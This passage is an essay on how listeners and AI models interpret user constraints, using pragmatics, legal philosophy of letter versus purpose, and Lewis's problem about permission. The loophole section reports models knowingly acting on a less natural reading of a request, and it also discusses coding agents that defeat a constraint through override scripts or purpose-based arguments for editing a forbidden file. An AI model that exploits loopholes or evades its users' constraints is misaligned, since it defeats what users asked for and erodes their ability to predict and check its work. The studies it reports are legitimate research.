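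Critics answer that the argument would also support false conclusions. Ruffino, following Cappelen, Lepore and Hawthorne, points out that the same reasoning would put a hidden place variable into arithmetic, because "Everywhere Mary goes, 2+2=4" makes sense. *Indexicality, Binding, Anaphora and A Priori Truth* also tries to reduce the argument to absurdity.

Ruffino also borrows an example from Christopher Gauker. A teacher who says "Everyone is present today" probably means everyone who regularly attends, but one who says "Not everyone is present today" probably means everyone enrolled. Since the second sentence only negates the first, a purely semantic account should give both the same domain. This objection seems weaker, because Stanley and Szabó let context supply the domain, and context may differ between the two occasions.

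Carston, like Sperber and Wilson, thinks that listeners can add to the explicit content of an utterance even when the grammar doesn't require it. Someone who says "I've eaten" usually means that they have eaten dinner that evening, although the sentence has no obvious place for either detail. Carston suggests that many such apparent additions will turn out to be adjustments to the meaning of a word. If so, the meaning of SPOILER* could include the restriction to this novel as well as the exclusion of the first ten chapters.

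Relevance theory has an advantage for interpreting constraints because it can widen a word's meaning as well as narrow it. A domain variable takes the overlap of two sets, so it can only remove things from what the noun covers. It could exclude spoilers for other novels, but it could not add hints that the word "spoilers" leaves out. This is no objection to Stanley and Szabó, who offer a theory of domains only, but a listener who relied on their variable would need a second process to include the hints.

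The remaining view is that the limit is an implicature. "Every bottle is empty" would literally be a false claim about all the bottles in the universe, and the listener would infer the sensible claim from it. Stanley and Szabó object that this makes many ordinary remarks false and can't explain sentences in which the relevant bottles vary by room. Ruffino replies to the first objection that people often communicate something true by saying something false, as in irony.

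Commands raise a further difficulty for this view. A ban on spoilers for every story ever told is not false or absurd. A model could obey it, and would then also obey the narrower ban. Its only reason to look for a narrower meaning would be that hardly anyone would want so much withheld.

The choice between a hidden variable and free enrichment probably matters little for a model's behaviour. Von Fintel (1999) thinks the approaches with and without an explicit variable probably assign the same meanings, so only evidence about syntax can decide between them. Two observations from the debate are useful on either view.

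Each phrase has its own domain, the set of things it covers. Von Fintel quotes an example in which a speaker discussing Sweden says that every tennis player looks like Björn Borg, and then that most people dislike foreign tennis players. "Most people" covers only Swedes, while "foreign tennis players" covers players from elsewhere. In "compare it with other detective novels, no spoilers", "novels" has to cover books other than the one being discussed, but that doesn't settle whether "spoilers" covers those books too.

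The other is that a domain is better understood as a description than as a fixed list. In an example from Stanley and Szabó, John always buys exactly 70 bottles and has just bought all 70 on the shelf. If the shelf had held a few more, he would not have bought every bottle, but this is true only if "every bottle" would have included the extra ones. Similarly, if the reader's constraint covers "what I haven't read", chapter 11 drops out once they finish it. A model that stored the constraint as "chapters 11 to 20" would then apply it too broadly.

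### Breaking an instruction or missing a hint

A model that tells the reader to keep an eye on the sister has broken an instruction if the ban on hints is part of what the user said, but has followed the instruction and missed a further wish if the ban is only implied. The reader would most naturally complain "I said no spoilers" rather than "you should have realised I didn't want hints either", which gives some support to the view that the ban on hints is part of the explicit content.

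The distinction also matters when a model withholds too much. If it refuses to recap chapter 3, it has obeyed the user's words but been unhelpful on the implicature view, whereas on the explicature view it has misunderstood the words, so it can't defend the refusal as a strict reading of the request.

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson (2016) says that explicitness comes in degrees. "He has to finish a paper" and "Billy Smith has to finish writing an academic paper soon" may communicate the same thing, but the second leaves less to inference. A user can likewise replace "no spoilers" with "don't reveal or hint at anything after chapter 10 of this novel", and it is harder to excuse a model that ignores the longer version.

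Kent Bach objects to calling content explicit when the listener has to infer part of it, and prefers the term "impliciture". Wilson replies that people can never put a thought fully into words, so no wording is completely explicit. If she is right, a user can reduce how much the model has to infer by writing more, but the model will always have to infer something.

Implicatures also vary in strength. Wilson and Sperber call an implicature strong if the listener needs it to make the utterance as relevant as they expect, and weak if it is one of several that would serve. In the question about the characters, "no spoilers" strongly implies that the reader still wants an answer based on the chapters they have read. It only weakly implies that they enjoy solving puzzles and might like a nudge to reread chapter 4. A listener who draws a weak implicature is partly responsible for it, so a model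 that offers the nudge shares responsibility for that decision with the reader.

### Wilson's objection to Levinson

Under Levinson's informativeness principle, listeners fill out a remark only as far as they judge the speaker's point to require. Wilson objects that the principle presupposes this judgment, when a theory of interpretation should explain how listeners make it. An agent told "don't touch the config" could follow the principle only if it already knew whether the developer's point was to protect one file or all the program's settings.

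Her other objections are to Levinson's idea that listeners narrow words towards a stereotype by default. "John is an Englishman" brings up one stereotype in a conversation about cooking and another in one about cricket. "Churchill was a man" can describe an ideal man rather than a typical one. Speakers also widen words about as often as they narrow them, so it is unclear why narrowing should be the default.

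Relevance theory may seem open to the same charge, since a listener's expectation of relevance plays much the same role as the speaker's point does for Levinson. Wilson's best answer is the hospital visit example, where Peter has just made a suggestion and so has a reason to expect a reply to it before he knows what Mary means. Listeners often have weaker independent evidence when they interpret a constraint. When a conversation opens with "Help me with this book, no spoilers", the listener has only a vague idea of how the constraint should be relevant, so relevance theory is not much more informative than Levinson's principle.

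### Objections and replies

Wilson and Sperber intend relevance as a comparison, which is their reply to the objection that nobody has a unit for effort or effect. Some aspects, such as processing time, can be measured, but people usually judge effort and effect by rough comparison, as they often judge weight and distance. Mary can tell that "chicken" is the more useful answer without counting the conclusions she draws.

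Wilson and Sperber accept that comparing interpretations by the effort they take and the conclusions they yield gives a clear result only in some cases. Reading a ban on spoilers to include hints takes more thought than reading it to cover only plain statements, but it also yields more conclusions. Relevance theory has no rule for weighing the extra effort against the extra conclusions, so it can't rank the two readings by itself.

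Bach and Davis raise a different objection, that the search for an interpretation has no natural end because a listener could always spend a little more effort and perhaps find a more relevant one. Wilson replies that they have confused maximal with optimal relevance, and that the listener stops at the first interpretation that is relevant enough.

She also rejects the charge that the theory is too vague to be proved false, and cites experiments by Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, who asked strangers in the street for the time. Of those with analogue watches, 97% rounded their answer. Of those with digital watches, 57% also rounded, though they could have read out the exact time with less trouble. When the questioner added "My watch has stopped", the share of analogue wearers who rounded fell to 49%. When the questioner mentioned an appointment at four o'clock, people gave more exact answers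 as four approached.

These results are hard to explain if speakers put literal truth first, and the results show that people adjust their precision to what the listener needs. They don't show where a listener will stop when widening a word like "spoiler". To predict this, the theory needs a description of the listener's expectations that doesn't depend on knowing how they interpreted the word. Without one, a relevance theorist could explain a narrow or a broad interpretation equally well after the fact.

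A third difficulty comes from inside the theory. If listeners take the path of least effort, we might expect them to try a word's ordinary meaning first and adjust it only if it fails. Relevance theorists deny that listeners do this, partly because experiments on figurative language suggest they don't. Leclercq reviews two replies in *Ad hoc concepts and the relevance heuristics*. Wilson proposed that words carry an instruction to build an ad hoc concept, and Carston proposed that words provide only a sketch of a concept, which the listener has to complete.

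Leclercq finds both replies rather post hoc. He suggests that the conflict disappears if a word's meaning is a range of possible uses rather than a single fixed concept. The dispute matters for constraints because a listener who started from the dictionary meaning of "spoiler" and stopped as soon as it gave a workable instruction would fail to see that the constraint also covers hints.

The procedure may also suit people better than language models. Wilson attributes the human tendency to maximise relevance to selection pressure for cognitive efficiency, whereas the interpretation a model produces most readily depends on its training. A person can treat the ease of an interpretation as evidence for it, because the speaker chose the words with a listener like them in mind. A model can do the same only to the extent that the interpretations it produces most readily are also the easiest for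 people.

A defender of the theory could reply that the model can try to predict which interpretation a person in its place would find first, instead of using its own effort as the guide. Its training on human writing gives it plenty of evidence about that. It also has to allow for knowing things the reader doesn't. If it has the whole plot available, the sister's guilt may be the first thing that comes up when the reader mentions her, although the reader could not have had it in mind. A friend who has finished the novel has the same problem. But a model doesn't have to stop at the first satisfactory interpretation, because it can produce several and compare how probable they are, as probabilistic models of interpretation do.

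## When the wording and the purpose of a constraint diverge

In relevance theory, a listener uses the speaker's purpose to work out what the words mean. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far to rely on purpose when applying a rule, because a judge who thinks mainly about a law's purpose may enforce something that nobody wrote down. Their standard example is a short ban with no list of exceptions, similar to the instruction "don't touch the config".

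### Hart's vehicles and Fuller's truck

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He thought people could not communicate rules at all without the core. Logic can't decide the cases in the penumbra, so whoever applies the rule has to choose, and should choose in light of what the rule ought to achieve.

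Hart criticised literal-minded judges who apply a ban on vehicles without asking what it is for. Such a judge thinks of a typical car, notices that it travels on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, and then treats those three features as the definition of a vehicle. The judge would therefore ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart with a case that seems to belong in the rule's core. Local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller largely agreed with Hart about the penumbra but rejected the idea that language alone could settle even the core. On Fuller's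 account, an ordinary car is an easy case only because it would defeat any purpose the ban might plausibly have, such as quiet or safety.

Fuller also asked what "improvement" means in the unfinished rule "All improvements must be promptly reported to". The word means almost nothing until we learn whether the report goes to the head nurse or to the town planning authority. "No changes" means nearly as little until the context shows whether the user has supplied a contract to translate or a program to test. Fuller's point is less convincing for "vehicle", or for "config" in a project with one settings file, because people can apply these words to typical cases before they know why anyone made the rule.

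Fuller's best example involves two men and a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. The passenger is the only one who has slept, but the law was presumably meant to stop what the other man did. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the second man, free the first and still be faithful to the law, by taking "sleep" to mean something like spreading oneself out to spend the night. A relevance theorist might write this adjusted meaning as SLEEP*.

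Schauer describes Fuller's "purpose" as the purpose that a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving, not simply whatever the drafters had in mind. A user's constraint, by contrast, has one living author, and the model is trying to serve that person's actual intention. But the model can't observe that intention, and its best evidence is often what a reasonable developer or reader would want.

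### Applying both views to a constraint

Suppose for the moment that the purpose of each rule in this table is known.

| What the action breaks | "No dogs", so that pets don't disturb diners | "Don't touch the config", so that the program keeps its current settings | "Nothing from after chapter 10", so that the reader can solve the mystery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording and purpose | Bringing a noisy dog | Changing the database address in the file | Naming the murderer |
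| Wording only | Bringing a guide dog | Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in the file | Mentioning the map printed after the last chapter |
| Purpose only | Bringing a squawking parrot | Writing a start-up script that overrides the file | Telling the reader to look again at the glove in chapter 3 |
| Neither | Bringing a friend | Fixing a bug in another file | Recapping chapter 3 |

Correcting the spelling mistake means editing the file, which is a central case of touching it. On Hart's view the constraint therefore forbids the correction, even if the developer would have done better to allow it. On Fuller's view an agent can't conclude that the constraint applies until it has considered what the developer was protecting. The constraint may not cover this correction, because the mistake is in a comment, which has no effect on the program.

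The views also differ over the glove. Chapter 3 is not after chapter 10 in any sense of the words, so Hart's core does not cover the hint, while Fuller's approach would rule it out. The views are closer on the start-up script. Someone could reasonably say that overriding a setting counts as touching the config, so the script falls in Hart's penumbra, where he too would consider the constraint's purpose.

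### How people judge the letter and the spirit

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) put cases like these to volunteers, most of them Brazilian. In one study, 200 people read about rules on shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. An action that broke only the text had a 62% chance of being judged a violation, compared with 22% for one that broke only the purpose. Both text and purpose affected the verdicts, but text mattered more, and the pattern was the same among people with legal training.

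An earlier study in the same paper gave 272 people a restaurant's rule banning dogs and told them that it was meant to avoid bothering customers. Only 23% thought that a cat broke the rule, and 27% thought that a robot dog did. Ninety percent thought that a dog so quiet that people mistook it for a toy broke the rule, but only 48% thought that a guide dog did. Neither the rule's text nor its purpose can explain that difference, because participants rated both animals as clearly dogs and about equally unlikely to bother anyone. The most likely explanation is that people already know of an exception for guide dogs. A user's constraint may have similar exceptions. Someone who asks for "just the recipe, no commentary" would probably still want to know that undercooked kidney beans are poisonous.

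The preference for text depends partly on how researchers ask. In a further study of 364 people, Struchiner and colleagues asked some participants only about the rule, or about the rule and its text. On a seven-point scale, these participants agreed about equally that text-only breaches (3.46) and purpose-only breaches (3.54) violated the rule. Participants who were also asked whether the person deserved moral blame agreed more strongly for text-only breaches (4.58), but about as much for purpose-only ones (3.45). Struchiner and colleagues favour a Gricean explanation, in which participants who have just answered a question about blame assume that the question about the rule is about something else. They also allow that the blame question may simply have given participants another place to express their moral views. On either explanation, the 62% and 22% may overstate how strongly people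 favour text when they judge a rule without answering other questions as well.

The weight people give to a rule's text also depends on how long they have to answer and whether they are encouraged to coordinate with others. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe an earlier experiment in which people had to answer either within 4 seconds or after a 15-second wait. Those who waited gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* reports a cross-national study that used a zero-tolerance rule on drinking and driving. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol breaks the rule's text but not its purpose, while one who has taken ecstasy does the opposite. Text and purpose both affected verdicts whatever the participants' nationality, but people relied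 more on the text when the researchers encouraged them to coordinate with others.

People can think someone broke a rule without thinking they deserve a penalty. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 American adults to imagine driving in a 55 mph zone. At 57 mph, 75% called their driving illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. At 87 mph, 88% thought they should get one. Because the two speeding offences differed in size, Garcia and colleagues also ran a parking study in which the offence stayed the same size. A car crossed the painted line either on the side next to a wall or on the side next to another space. About 52% found a ticket acceptable when the car crossed on the wall side, and 97% did when it crossed towards the other space.

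Their study of disabled parking tested cases where the rule's wording conflicted with its purpose. Sixty people imagined being either a disabled driver using a friend's car that lacked the required plate, or a driver who had the plate but no disability.

| Judgment | Disabled driver, no plate | Non-disabled driver with plate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parking was illegal | 83% | 23% |
| It violated the law's intention | 37% | 80% |
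| The driver should get a ticket | 57% | 33% |

Garcia and colleagues stress that a third of participants would ticket a driver who had broken no written rule. But more would ticket the disabled driver, who had broken only the letter of the rule, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The result therefore does not show that the spirit matters more than the letter.

The middle row probably matters most for a user's constraint. Most participants wouldn't punish the non-disabled driver, but 80% thought the driver had defeated the law's purpose. A developer who finds that a start-up script has overridden the settings may likewise admit that the agent never touched the config and still be angry.

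### The same cases put to language models

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Nunes and colleagues gave such cases to 13 language models. They worried that models might have memorised the published examples, so they wrote matching new ones. For instance, they replaced a naughty pet monkey in the restaurant with a squawking parrot. The first experiment tested 115 people and four models, running each model 240 times. Each person or run got either the old cases or the new ones. Text and purpose both affected the verdicts of the people and every model.

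People gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases, and so did all four models. Nunes and colleagues had expected people to treat the two sets alike. This is good evidence against memorisation, since the models could not have read about a difference that the researchers had not foreseen. Four newer models then judged the cases under different system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) and with the answer scale reversed. Their average verdicts still followed the human averages closely, with a median correlation of 0.91.

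Nunes and colleagues varied how much five recent models could reason before answering, and found no detectable effect for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the text as its reasoning increased, whereas people gave the text more weight when they had to wait.

These results show that models can consider both the letter and the spirit of a rule when judging someone else's conduct. They don't show that a model can find a purpose nobody has mentioned, because each case included the purpose. Most of the human experiments have the same limitation, but it matters more for models because users who say "don't touch the config" rarely say why. The models' answers also varied less than people's. A model that gives nearly the same verdict every time will disagree with many users on a question that divides people as evenly as the guide dog case.

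### Loopholes

Someone who uses a loophole understands what the speaker meant but deliberately acts on another reading, unlike the listeners discussed so far, who were trying to get the constraint right. Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who must eat some beans before dessert, eats two, and holds out a hand for a cookie. In another example, a mother tells her daughter not to call her brother, and the daughter texts him.

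Under this definition, an agent uses a loophole only if it understands what the speaker wants. Murthy and colleagues note that a machine which achieves a badly specified goal in an unwanted way has not used a loophole, because it never worked out what its designers wanted and is only doing what they specified. Likewise, an agent that overrides the config has used a loophole only if it recognised that the developer wanted the settings left alone. If it overrode the config because it misread the constraint, it made a mistake.

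Most of what we know about how people respond when wording and purpose diverge comes from Bridgers and colleagues. They built 36 scenarios from real anecdotes and had 180 American adults rate 12 each, four ending in compliance, four in a loophole and four in open refusal. Participants judged how much trouble the person would get into, how upset the other party would be, and how funny they would find it. Participants expected loopholes to cause less trouble and upset than refusal, and saw humour in them. Children as young as five make similar distinctions. People are also more inclined to use a loophole than to refuse outright when the request comes from someone with power over them, such as a parent or a boss.

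Murthy and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models that are now outdated. Many predicted that using a loophole would cause less trouble than refusing, but none recognised the humour. Only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 reliably invented loopholes when asked.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models would act on a loophole themselves. A system prompt told the model to keep as many of its gold rings, or other objects, as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Eleven of the 14 models scored perfectly on a separate multiple-choice check of whether they knew that "some" normally suggests more than one. One of the eleven, Llama-3.1-70B, still handed over a single item in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini-2.0-Flash behaved similarly, while other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally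 gave more than one.

The models that used the loophole did so regardless of the stakes. They gave away only one object even when they had 10,000, and the object's price made no difference, though one would expect a person to be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars. In the scenarios from Bridgers and colleagues, the models also did not respond consistently to whether the request came from a superior, an equal or a subordinate.

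Choi and colleagues also tested rules whose grammar allows two readings. In a card game, a player scores 10 points for drawing a card with a diamond shape and a white background or the letter H, and 90 points for any other card. Suppose the player draws a black, heart-shaped card with an H. The card scores 10 if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped. The researchers also swapped the two scores, so that a model could do well on both versions only by changing how it read the rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more often than any other model, but far from every time. A parallel test with tax laws is harder to interpret, because many models predicted that the government would prefer the lower payment, so the test may have posed no conflict for them.

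In all these tests the model had a reason to look for a loophole, because the system prompt gave it a goal that conflicted with the user's request. Handing over one ring was arguably the best way to follow both instructions. The 318 trials show that a model can understand a user and still act on a less natural reading when another instruction favours it. They don't show how often a model would do this without a reason to keep the rings, and they are weak evidence of how it would treat a reader who simply asks for "no spoilers". A closer comparison would be a bookshop's assistant whose system prompt tells it to promote sequels, including the one whose title reveals who survives.

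A user can also create a milder conflict unintentionally. When a developer tells an agent to fix a bug without touching the config, the constraint makes the bug harder to fix, which is one reason to watch for coding agents that exceed a request. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that if such an agent writes the override script, the developer can't assume it misunderstood.

### The case for keeping to the wording

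Struchiner and colleagues summarise the legal arguments for following a rule's text, several of which come from Schauer. Following the text takes less time and effort than working out the best result in each case. It may also lead to fewer mistakes overall, because people often misjudge consequences. And people who disagree about what is good can still know what a clear rule requires of them. The legal philosophers Alexander and Sherwin add that even people with perfect motives would need such rules, since they would not know everything. A perfectly well-meaning model would need them for the same reason.

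If an agent follows the wording of a ban on editing one file, the developer can predict what it will leave alone and can check the file afterwards. It would be much harder to check that the agent had done nothing to defeat an unstated purpose. Following the wording also means the agent doesn't have to guess the developer's motives. The table above assumed that the developer wanted to preserve the program's settings. But if an auditor has just approved the exact file, even correcting a comment would cause trouble, and the developer might not have told the agent about the audit.

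Fuller himself described how reasoning from purpose can go wrong. A judge finds a law against selling absinthe, decides that its purpose is to promote health, believes that absinthe is healthy, and concludes that the law requires everyone to sell and drink it. An agent could make the same mistake when a developer bans changes to a config file. It could decide that the ban is meant to keep the program working, believe that the program will work only if the config changes, and conclude that it should edit the file.

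Fuller argued that a rule has a structure, partly given by its relation to other rules, and that a judge may interpret creatively within that structure but not go beyond it. He thought it would be evasive to say that judges should just use common sense, though he admitted that the structure has its own penumbra of unclear cases. One modest version of his idea, applied to a user's constraint, is that the constraint must rule out at least some actions that would otherwise help with the task. The agent's argument fails this test because it would permit editing the config whenever an edit was useful.

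The argument from predictability also has a weakness, because a literal reading is predictable only if the user expects one. Most people in the rabbit experiment took a ban on dogs and cats to exclude some other animals too, and a model that allowed the rabbit would have surprised them.

### The case for purpose

The main argument for following a constraint's purpose over its wording is that users can't write a ban on things they haven't foreseen, such as a hint about the glove. Garcia and colleagues suggest other reasons why a law's wording can differ from its purpose. Lawmakers have to trade precision against brevity, and they may overestimate how obvious their intentions are. Both problems are likely to be worse for someone typing a four-word constraint.

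The usual reply is that a rule can have several purposes, or one purpose that people can describe in several ways. Struchiner and colleagues give the example of an ambulance in the park. If the purpose is to prevent accidents, the ambulance should stay out, but if the purpose is to do the best thing overall, it should come in. Similarly, if the developer wants to keep the service running, the constraint would permit the spelling correction but not the override script. If the developer wants to avoid clashing with a colleague who is editing the same file, it would permit the script but not the correction. If the developer wants to preserve the version the auditor approved, it would probably rule out both.

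Fuller's remark about cars is a partial answer. The agent can tell that changing the database address in the file is wrong without knowing which of the three accounts is right, because the change is wrong on all of them. But it needs to know which account is right before it can use the constraint's purpose to excuse the spelling correction.

That makes it riskier to use purpose to permit what the wording forbids than to forbid what the wording permits. The first kind of mistake, such as the absinthe argument, removes the protection the user asked for, while the second makes the model somewhat less helpful. The experiments partly fit this, since people more often see a violation when someone breaks the text than when someone breaks only the purpose. But treating the wording as a minimum can't be an absolute rule, since half the participants in the restaurant study let in the guide dog even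 though the wording forbade it.

Extending a constraint to serve its purpose can also be dangerous. Fuller illustrates this by comparing a law against playing golf on Sundays with a law that compels people to attend church. Both may aim to increase church attendance, but a non-believer could tolerate the first and would find the second an affront. Fuller thought that too much attention to purpose could push laws of the first kind towards the second. A model could make the same mistake if it took the purpose of "no spoilers" to be the reader's enjoyment of the novel. It might hide the fact that critics disliked the book, or refuse to reveal the ending to a reader who sincerely asked for it.

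## How a constraint changes during a conversation

A user can loosen a constraint later in the conversation. For example, a reader who said "no spoilers" at chapter 10 may ask how the book ends, or a developer who banned changes to the config may add, "OK, you can raise the timeout." The effect of a new ban on existing bans is fairly easy to state. In *A Problem about Permission* (1975), the philosopher David Lewis found the effect of a permission much harder to state, because people who lift part of a ban seldom say how much they are lifting.

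### Lewis's problem about permission

Lewis imagines a game in which a master controls a slave by talking to him, though an employer and a worker would do just as well. He calls the set of actions permissible for the worker at a given moment the sphere of permissibility. (Strictly, its members are possible worlds, or complete ways that things could go.) Everything is permissible when the game begins, and the worker tries to stay inside the sphere as it changes.

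A command shrinks the sphere. Let P be the sphere before the employer speaks, and let [φ] be all the courses of action in which the worker does what the command φ requires. The new sphere is the overlap of the two:

new sphere = P ∩ [φ]

When an employer gives a new order, the courses of action that don't comply with it are ruled out. No others should be removed or brought back, because the employer asked for nothing more and gave no new permission. Similarly, if a user says "no spoilers" and then "under 200 words", the model can choose only from replies that satisfy both.

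Lewis shows that permitting φ doesn't simply expand the sphere from P to the union P ∪ [φ], because that would add every way of doing φ, including ways that are still forbidden. Suppose the employer has told the worker to carry rocks every day of the week and never to drink the employer's wine. On Thursday the employer says that the worker may take tomorrow off. The union would add every course of action in which the worker does no work on Friday, including those in which he also stays away on Saturday or drinks the wine on Friday. The employer has permitted neither, and didn't need to say so, because "somehow, that is understood". The new sphere must be P together with only part of [φ], and Lewis's problem is to say which part.

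Lewis points out that a permission can partly undo several earlier commands without fully undoing any of them. For example, "You can raise the timeout" undoes a little of "don't touch the config", and perhaps a little of "don't change anything that needs a restart".

### The answers Lewis rejected

The proposal that the sphere should grow as little as possible permits too little, because it would add only one course of action, and a worker with a day off normally has some choice about how to spend it. Yablo adds in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility* that this wouldn't even solve the problem, since the added course might be one in which the worker also takes Saturday off.

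Lewis objects to the proposal that a permission allows only the new courses of action that most resemble the old ones. The worker would then have to spend Friday lifting weights, which is the nearest thing to carrying rocks. A different measure of resemblance might give the right result, but choosing the measure is the original problem again. Yablo objects more generally that a permission should cancel the earlier command cleanly, whereas on this proposal the command still shapes the holiday "from beyond the grave". A model that made the same mistake would give only a victim's initials after being told that it could name her, because initials are the closest thing to withholding the name.

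Lewis has more sympathy for the idea that some impermissible acts are closer to being permissible than others. Taking Friday and Saturday off was worse than taking only Friday off, so permission to take Friday off makes only the lesser offence permissible. A worker who can't obey fully could also use this ranking to decide what to do instead. But the ranking must change with every command and permission, and Lewis has no rule for that. Yablo thinks it also fails to lift exactly the right part of a ban. Suppose an employer bans eating animals and then allows lobster. Nibbling a lobster was a smaller offence than eating a whole one, so the ranking would permit only a nibble, but the permission surely covers more.

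The worker could also consider the employer's purposes. Drinking the wine doesn't serve them, so it stays forbidden. Lewis objected that a worker who knows those purposes could serve them directly and ignore the commands, while one who doesn't know them can't work out what the permission covers. The worker might know just enough to interpret permissions and too little to do without commands, but Lewis found it hard to believe that the game depends on such a delicate balance.

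The balance between knowing and not knowing someone's purposes seems less delicate for a user's constraint. A model usually knows that readers of detective novels want to be surprised, but not which surprises this reader would give up for an answer. Yablo's objection is harder to meet. If an employer wants rocks at the top of a hill and gives a worker the day off, the day off that best serves the employer's purpose is one on which the worker invites friends to a rock-carrying contest. Reasoning from a purpose can help a model see what a permission leaves out, but it can also lead the model to take back what the user has just granted.

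Lewis's last candidate treats the sphere as a list of requirements and strikes out any that conflict with the permission. Two lists that ban exactly the same changes can give different results, depending on how they are written. If a ban on changing the config has one line for each setting, "you can raise the timeout" strikes out only the timeout line. If one line covers all the network settings, the same permission also allows changes to the server's address. In one of Lewis's versions, one requirement is that the worker carry rocks every morning of the week, and another is that he carry them every afternoon. Both conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees Saturday as well.

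Lewis does not arrive at a rule, and he doubts that a fully definite one could be right, because some cases are unclear in themselves. In an example he takes from Thomas Cornides, a parent tells a child to play only after doing homework, and to watch television only if the child plays. Then the parent allows the child to watch television without doing the homework. Lewis thinks it could remain unclear whether the child may watch television without playing, even to someone who knew everything relevant about the family.

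### Yablo's reply, and who the victim is

Yablo starts from the failures of the list. Some lists give absurd results, such as freeing the worker from all his duties or from none, and ruling these out leaves only lists that amount to two commands. In his notation S is the sphere before the permission:

S = [not φ] ∩ [ψ]

The first part forbids exactly what the employer is now permitting, φ. The other part, ψ, is everything else the employer requires, and it must allow φ. The permission removes the first part, so ψ is the new sphere. The equation doesn't determine ψ, because many different sets satisfy it.

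To choose among them, Yablo looks at why each course of action was impermissible. A course stays impermissible if some reason against it could have held even if the worker had obeyed the ban that the employer has now lifted. Missing Saturday is such a reason, because the worker could have missed Saturday after working on Friday. So is drinking the wine. Taking Friday off and working the other days becomes permissible, because the missed Friday was the only reason against it.

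Suppose the reader of the detective novel knows from its cover that there will be a second murder. At chapter 10, the reader has said "no spoilers", but now says, "OK, you can tell me who the victim is." Yablo's rule sorts the possible replies as follows.

| Reply | What "no spoilers" had against it | After the permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the victim | It names the victim | Permissible |
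| Names the victim and the murderer | It also names the murderer | Off limits |
| Names the victim and describes the poison | It also gives away the method | Off limits |
| Names the victim and says who finds the body | It also reveals a later scene | Off limits |

Suppose a user asks a model not to name the victim or the murderer in a mystery, then later says it can name the victim. The model still shouldn't name the murderer. A reply could reveal the murderer without naming the victim, so the user's objection to learning who the murderer is still applies.

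Naming the victim also tells the reader that the character dies, will not be alive in the sequel, and did not commit the second murder, so the model may as well confirm these facts if the reader asks. It can likewise confirm that a character the reader feared for is not the victim of this murder, but it shouldn't add that he survives the book.

Those inseparable facts also cause trouble for the rule. A reply could reveal that a character dies without saying that she is the murder victim, for instance by describing her funeral. If the rule is applied strictly, her death is then a further reason against naming her, and the permission has no effect. Her death shouldn't count as a separate reason here, but to justify that we have to decide how to divide the original ban into parts, much as Lewis had to choose between lists. The rule alone doesn't determine how to divide it, but Yablo bases the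 rule on a wider theory of what makes statements true or false, which may supply the answer.

He also accepts that the rule leaves some cases open. An employer might tell a worker to carry exactly one shovel and keep it clean, then drop the requirement of exactly one. Carrying a clean shovel and a dirty one is still impermissible, but carrying none is neither permissible nor impermissible. The same problem arises if a reader asks a model for exactly one hint, and a vague one, and then says "it needn't be exactly one". Two vague hints are fine, but it isn't clear whether the model may give none.

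Parsons (2013), in *Permissives and Epistemic Modals*, argues that any rule for retracting part of a command will meet Lewis's objections, and proposes to do without one. On his view, a permission contradicts the earlier command rather than expanding the sphere of permissibility, so the speakers go back to a point before the contradiction and withdraw the whole command. The rest of the command then returns as an implicature, by Grice's maxim of quantity. An employer who wanted to give the whole week off could have said so, and the worker therefore infers that they must still work the other days. Likewise, a reader who was ready to learn the murderer's name could have asked for it as briefly as they asked for the victim's, so a model can infer that they still don't want to know it.

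This avoids dividing the ban into reasons, and it lets the topic affect the result. But like the quantity argument, it is weak on facts that take longer to mention, such as who finds the body. It also treats what is left of the ban as something the reader only implied, yet a model that then named the murderer would seem to have broken an instruction. Parsons admits that there is no general procedure for deciding how far back to go, and that people have to "muddle by".

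Users sometimes permit things that nobody has banned. In Yablo's example, a camp counsellor announces, out of the blue, that the children may climb trees to rescue kittens. The children learn something about the limits of rules they haven't heard yet. A developer who opens with "you can edit the tests" similarly tells the agent that later bans probably won't cover the tests, and perhaps also that a ban on something else is coming.

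### What signals that a constraint has lapsed

In Lewis's game, nothing changes until the employer speaks, but users often change a constraint without saying so, as when the reader at chapter 10 asks how the book ends. If the model treats this request only as a command, it has no permissible reply, because any reply that obeys the request breaks the old constraint. Lewis thought the employer should first permit the act and then command it. He mentioned that a command could count as preceded by a tacit permission, but considered this unnecessary for his game. Real users rely on tacit permission, since hardly anyone says "I permit you to tell me the ending" before asking for it.

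Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, gives this kind of adjustment a larger role. He compares a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines what counts as correct play. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking doesn't change the score to four balls. In a conversation, however, when someone says something that would be acceptable only if the score were different, the score tends to change to make it acceptable. Lewis calls this accommodation. The score includes what the speakers take for granted and the boundary of what is permissible.

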